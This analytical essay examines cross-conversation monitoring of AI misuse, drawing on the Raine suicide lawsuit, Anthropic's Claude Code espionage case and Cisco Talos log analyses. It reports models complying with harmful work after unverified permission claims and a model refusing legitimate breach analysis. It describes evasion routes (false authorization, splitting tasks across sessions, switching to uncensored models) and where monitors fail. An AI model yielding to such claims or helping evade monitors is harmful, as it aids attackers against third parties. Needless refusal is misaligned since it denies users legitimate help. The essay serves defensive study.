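The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, has sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that the system never stopped a conversation. An image he uploaded on his last day allegedly scored 0%. Fortune (2025) also reports the family's claim that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

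If those numbers are right, the message-by-message check flagged many messages, but nothing added up the flags and acted on the total. A weekly count would have shown the rise but not its cause. The family says Raine was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March, and more messages produce more flags.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. Both sides' figures could be accurate. The chatbot could have made a hundred correct referrals in conversations that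 were unsafe as a whole, and the 377 flags don't establish what caused the death.

Other plaintiffs have since made similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following Florida's in June. A California court is handling many of the private cases together. These are allegations, and OpenAI is contesting the litigation.

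### What OpenAI has changed

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that hands sensitive moments in a chat to a more careful model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that "routing happens on a per-message basis". The system makes a new decision for each message, but it could still read earlier messages to make that decision.

A month later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

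A bigger change followed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that record signs of serious risk in one chat for use in later ones. A model trained for this task writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So ChatGPT may answer an ordinary-looking question more carefully because of what the same user wrote the week before.

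In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factuality, and a mistaken note can affect more than one chat. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

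According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information a user could misuse if that user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.

### Ordinary tasks in an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps.

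Each task looked legitimate on its own. But Anthropic describes a false claim of permission as "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained activity, but the campaign was already under way. At the campaign's peak, the group sent several requests a second, a pattern visible only across many requests. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

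In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of this kind of misuse based on hackers' prompt logs, the records that AI tools leave on a user's machine. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online.

Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. "Most of the time", the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos also lists splitting work across sessions as an effective route, but judges, without a count, that plain claims of permission are more common. The sample may understate splitting because it comes from people careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful attackers may be better at both splitting work and hiding their logs.

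The distinction affects which defenses are worth building. A monitor with a wider view can help against splitting, but even one that reads every word can't tell whether someone owns the computers they claim to own. In one of Talos's cases, a model recognized a bulk email operation as close to phishing, then dropped its objection after a single unverified claim about the mailing list, even though the data set names it could see suggested the claim was false. In another, the model became suspicious as the conversation went on, but it had already built the basic tool.

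### Account histories and summaries of summaries

The simplest way to look beyond single items is to keep a history for each account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems, including blocklists, that flag activity for trained staff, who then consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. Staff can ban the account and the same user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

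Counting flags is easy, but the count depends on how much someone writes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, independently of one another. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a week will almost never get three or more flags in a week, while someone who sends 3,000 will in about 58% of weeks. Dividing the flags by the number of messages corrects for this, but then a few serious messages may barely raise the rate for someone who also sends thousands of ordinary ones.

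Counting flagged items is also useless when no single item is flagged. An agent that clicks a button on a website might be testing the site or working for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and each click looks the same either way. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic approached this problem after it let Claude operate computers in October 2024.

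A model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary includes what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A second pass then reads hundreds of summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. A staff member who agrees that the pattern looks suspicious then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

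Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, far too many for a model to read at once. Summarizing each interaction in 300 tokens reduces the total to 90,000.

Staff compared individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The system also flagged some dangerous purchases that its instructions had not listed. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts reliable too, but published no error rates for them. Apart from the activity of known safety testers, the most harmful behavior they had seen was a small amount of advertising spam, so their experience is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a skilled attacker.

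A second pass that reads only summaries can't recover a detail that the first pass left out, and a monitor that scores extracts has the same limitation. Suppose a harmful pattern depends on one detail from each of ten interactions, and each summary independently keeps its detail 98% of the time. All ten details would survive in only 82% of cases.

### Cash deposits and prescriptions

Banks and pharmacies have added up harmless-looking items for decades. An American bank must file a report when a customer's cash deposits, or cash withdrawals, total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must combine transactions at different branches if it knows they are by or for the same person. A café owner who deposits $4,000 in the morning and $7,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, although neither deposit would alone.

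This is a running total with a fixed limit and a daily reset, and software can compute it exactly. The total covers only one institution and one day. Federal law partly makes up for that by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, and by requiring banks to report suspicious activity separately.

Under such a rule, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. It is hard to measure how much crime the reports prevent, partly because the rule applies nationwide and leaves no comparison group.

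Enforcement has also hurt people whose money was legal. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a government watchdog, reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authorities had pursued people for breaking up deposits. The money was legal in 91% of the cases where inspectors could establish its source. A shop may have innocent reasons for making many deposits below the limit, and the pattern alone does not reveal them. Congress restricted seizures in such cases in 2019.

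Prescription databases go further by pooling records from different businesses. Pharmacies report the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense to a state database, where a doctor or pharmacist can look up what a patient has received elsewhere. These records can reveal accumulation, such as a normal supply from each of several doctors at once, and combination, such as an opioid from one doctor and a sedative from another.

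States adopted these databases at different times, so researchers can compare them. Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, found that signs of misuse fell where the law required doctors to consult the database, but found no effect where consulting it was optional.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. A review by Fink and colleagues (2018), *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses*, found only low-strength evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that examined heroin overdoses found an increase after the databases were introduced. Some people may have switched to heroin, which pharmacies don't record.

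### Sharing between AI companies

AI companies are mostly like the banks, since each adds up what happens on its own service. Anthropic stresses that it can see only how people use Claude. It told industry partners about the espionage campaign and called for more sharing of information about threats.

Companies can share details of banned accounts fairly easily, but the shared list is another item-level blocklist, with accounts as the items. Companies can use it to stop a known offender who reappears under the same details, but not to detect a plan whose parts each look acceptable to the company that sees them.

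To find a plan like that, companies would have to pool records of ordinary use, as pharmacies do. Prescription records have a few fixed fields, such as the drug, the amount and the date, but a chat can contain anything, including details that together identify the user. The privacy budgets that protect statistical totals are difficult to apply to text. Exchanging records only during an investigation would expose fewer people, but companies would need a reason for suspicion first.

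### Who is behind an account

Account histories also depend on knowing which accounts belong together. In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's automated system had detected the perpetrator's account in June 2025 and that OpenAI had banned it after human review. The reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI then required before contacting the police.

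OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed a second account belonging to the same person, which the company discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. OpenAI has also made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the first account. More flexible criteria would not have helped OpenAI link the second account to the first, so that failure needs a different remedy.

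Stricter identity checks would make accounts easier to link. They would also deter some people from asking about an illness or an abusive partner, and they would not guarantee that the account holder is the person typing.

An account can also contain several people's activity. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google's threat researchers see growing demand for stolen AI accounts, with prices more than doubling in 2026. A monitor that combines all activity on a stolen account may attribute the thief's activity to the owner. Families and colleagues who share a login create a milder version of this problem.

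Some activity never reaches a provider. Talos watched one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no account history for a company to examine. As with the prescription databases, closer monitoring in one place may move some of the harm elsewhere.

### The cost of keeping and using the record

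A monitor can combine evidence across conversations only if that evidence has been kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both blocking and logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anthropic could investigate later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

A model then flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Keeping the transcripts made this check possible, but it also meant people read chats that turned out to give little cause for concern.

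Deleting records sooner protects users but keeps the monitor from detecting slower patterns. If a company deleted its notes after 30 days, for example, it couldn't connect two warning signs two months apart.

Privacy also affects what a company does with a warning. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

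In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users given in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI accepts that a detector must raise some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare cases.

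Outsiders can't yet judge how well OpenAI manages this trade-off for violence. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is many or few, or how many of the referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

False suspicion can also do harm in an emergency. Cisco Talos reports that when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyze the evidence, which delayed the response. The investigators knew about the refusal, and it applied to particular requests, whereas a mistaken suspicion attached to an account can affect every later chat. Users whom OpenAI bans can appeal, but users who get more cautious answers because of an inaccurate note may never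 learn that the note exists.
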